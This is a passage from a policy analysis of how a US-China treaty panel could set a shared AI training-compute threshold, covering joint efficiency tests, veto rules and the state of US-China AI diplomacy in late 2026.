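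If the new results still differ from the original reports, the teams can swap one part of the procedure at a time to find out why. Suppose they find that the strict team's recipe is 1.6 times as efficient, and that differences in how long models had to answer and in how the teams counted operations each account for a factor of 1.25. These three factors multiply to 2.5, which is the whole gap between the teams' results. The panel should then use the better recipe, and take the answering time and the counting rule from the treaty. If the treaty's rules match the lenient team's on both, the gain is 2 × 1.6 = 3.2. If they match the strict team's on both, the gain is 5.

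A sensible rule would use the geometric mean of the two reports when they are within a factor of 2 of each other and require a joint test otherwise. With the measurement errors assumed above, honest teams would need a joint test in fewer than one year in four. A state could still exaggerate within the factor of 2, so the panel should also run a joint test in some randomly chosen years. If the joint test fails or one side refuses to take part, the jointly appointed outsiders could choose between each side's final offer.

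The lenient state could withhold its best recipe from a joint test, so the panel would still depend on the strict state or published research for evidence of larger gains.

### Whether rivals can accept any figure

A more basic objection is that no panel can settle the figure, because any figure would strengthen one state relative to the other. Governments that see AI as the basis of military and economic power will care about who gains, even if a lower threshold would make both safer. On this view, scientists can agree on a figure only when it does not matter, and once it does, each government will replace or ignore its scientists.

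The objection is a serious one, but a common threshold shifts relative power less directly than a quota does. Cutting the limit from 5 × 10^23 to 2 × 10^23 FLOP reduces the largest legal run by the same factor for both states. A state whose methods are twice as efficient as the other's will usually keep about that advantage at the lower limit. Relative power shifts because of assets that the threshold does not cover. A low limit protects the lead of a state that already has the strongest models, because its rival cannot train new ones to match them. It also reduces the advantage of having more chips, because a state with a modest supply has enough for the largest legal run.

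The United States might gain in the first way and lose in the second, so it would not always know which figure to want. China would face the same uncertainty in reverse. This makes it somewhat easier for the parties to agree on a procedure before they have any results.

A fixed procedure also limits what the two governments can argue about. Without one, they bargain each year over where to set the threshold between 2 × 10^23 and 5 × 10^23 FLOP, and each can demand concessions on trade or arms in return for agreeing. Once the procedure is fixed, a government that dislikes the result has to identify a broken rule, a faulty run or a miscount, and the other side can check the complaint. The governments still have to bargain hard over the method, but they do so once, when they draft it, rather than every year.

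The panel works only if its figure takes effect without another political vote. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, either state can veto the panel's figure after seeing it, which brings back yearly bargaining. The treaty could limit the veto to changes in the method and let the annual figure take effect unless both states reject it. Each state would give up some control but could still withdraw from the treaty if the figures became intolerable.

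No procedure can persuade a government that does not want a limit. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed agreement would cede the American lead in AI, and say that as of mid-2025 neither power was worried enough to agree to a halt.

### The American and Chinese positions in late 2026

On 26 September 2026, just after a three-day summit with President Xi in Washington, President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Asked about cooperation with China, he replied, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). A treaty panel would need that kind of openness, although sealed submissions would limit how much each side revealed.

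Three days later, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred name for AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding", but it relies on companies to police themselves and mentions possible future laws only vaguely. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start". All six signatories are American companies, so the accord gives China no reason to trust their figures. *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (The Star, 2026) covers both the accord and Trump's refusal to work jointly on safety.

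The September summit produced the dialogue and the incident line. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) describes no major breakthroughs, but cites analysts who thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" and announced an "SI Dialogue", while the Chinese State Council announced an "AI Dialogue". The difference in names hardly matters for a hotline, but a treaty would need the same definitions in both languages.

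In November the agenda moved slightly closer to measurement. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". This falls far short of running tests together, but an efficiency panel would first have to agree on how to run a test. Scher and colleagues also suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building, and adding restrictions later.

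Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for cooperation on safety and for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Xi's position is more favourable to a panel, but supporting cooperation in general is much easier than admitting foreign inspectors to Chinese data centres or accepting a limit on training.

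The next day Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how this will work. Such an understanding doesn't require a shared measure, which is probably one reason the two leaders could reach it.

On 16 November, in the same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Bessent called a continued American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and said China was probably many years behind in building its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A government that expects its lead to last has little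 reason to accept equal limits. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs appear to be the main unfinished business.
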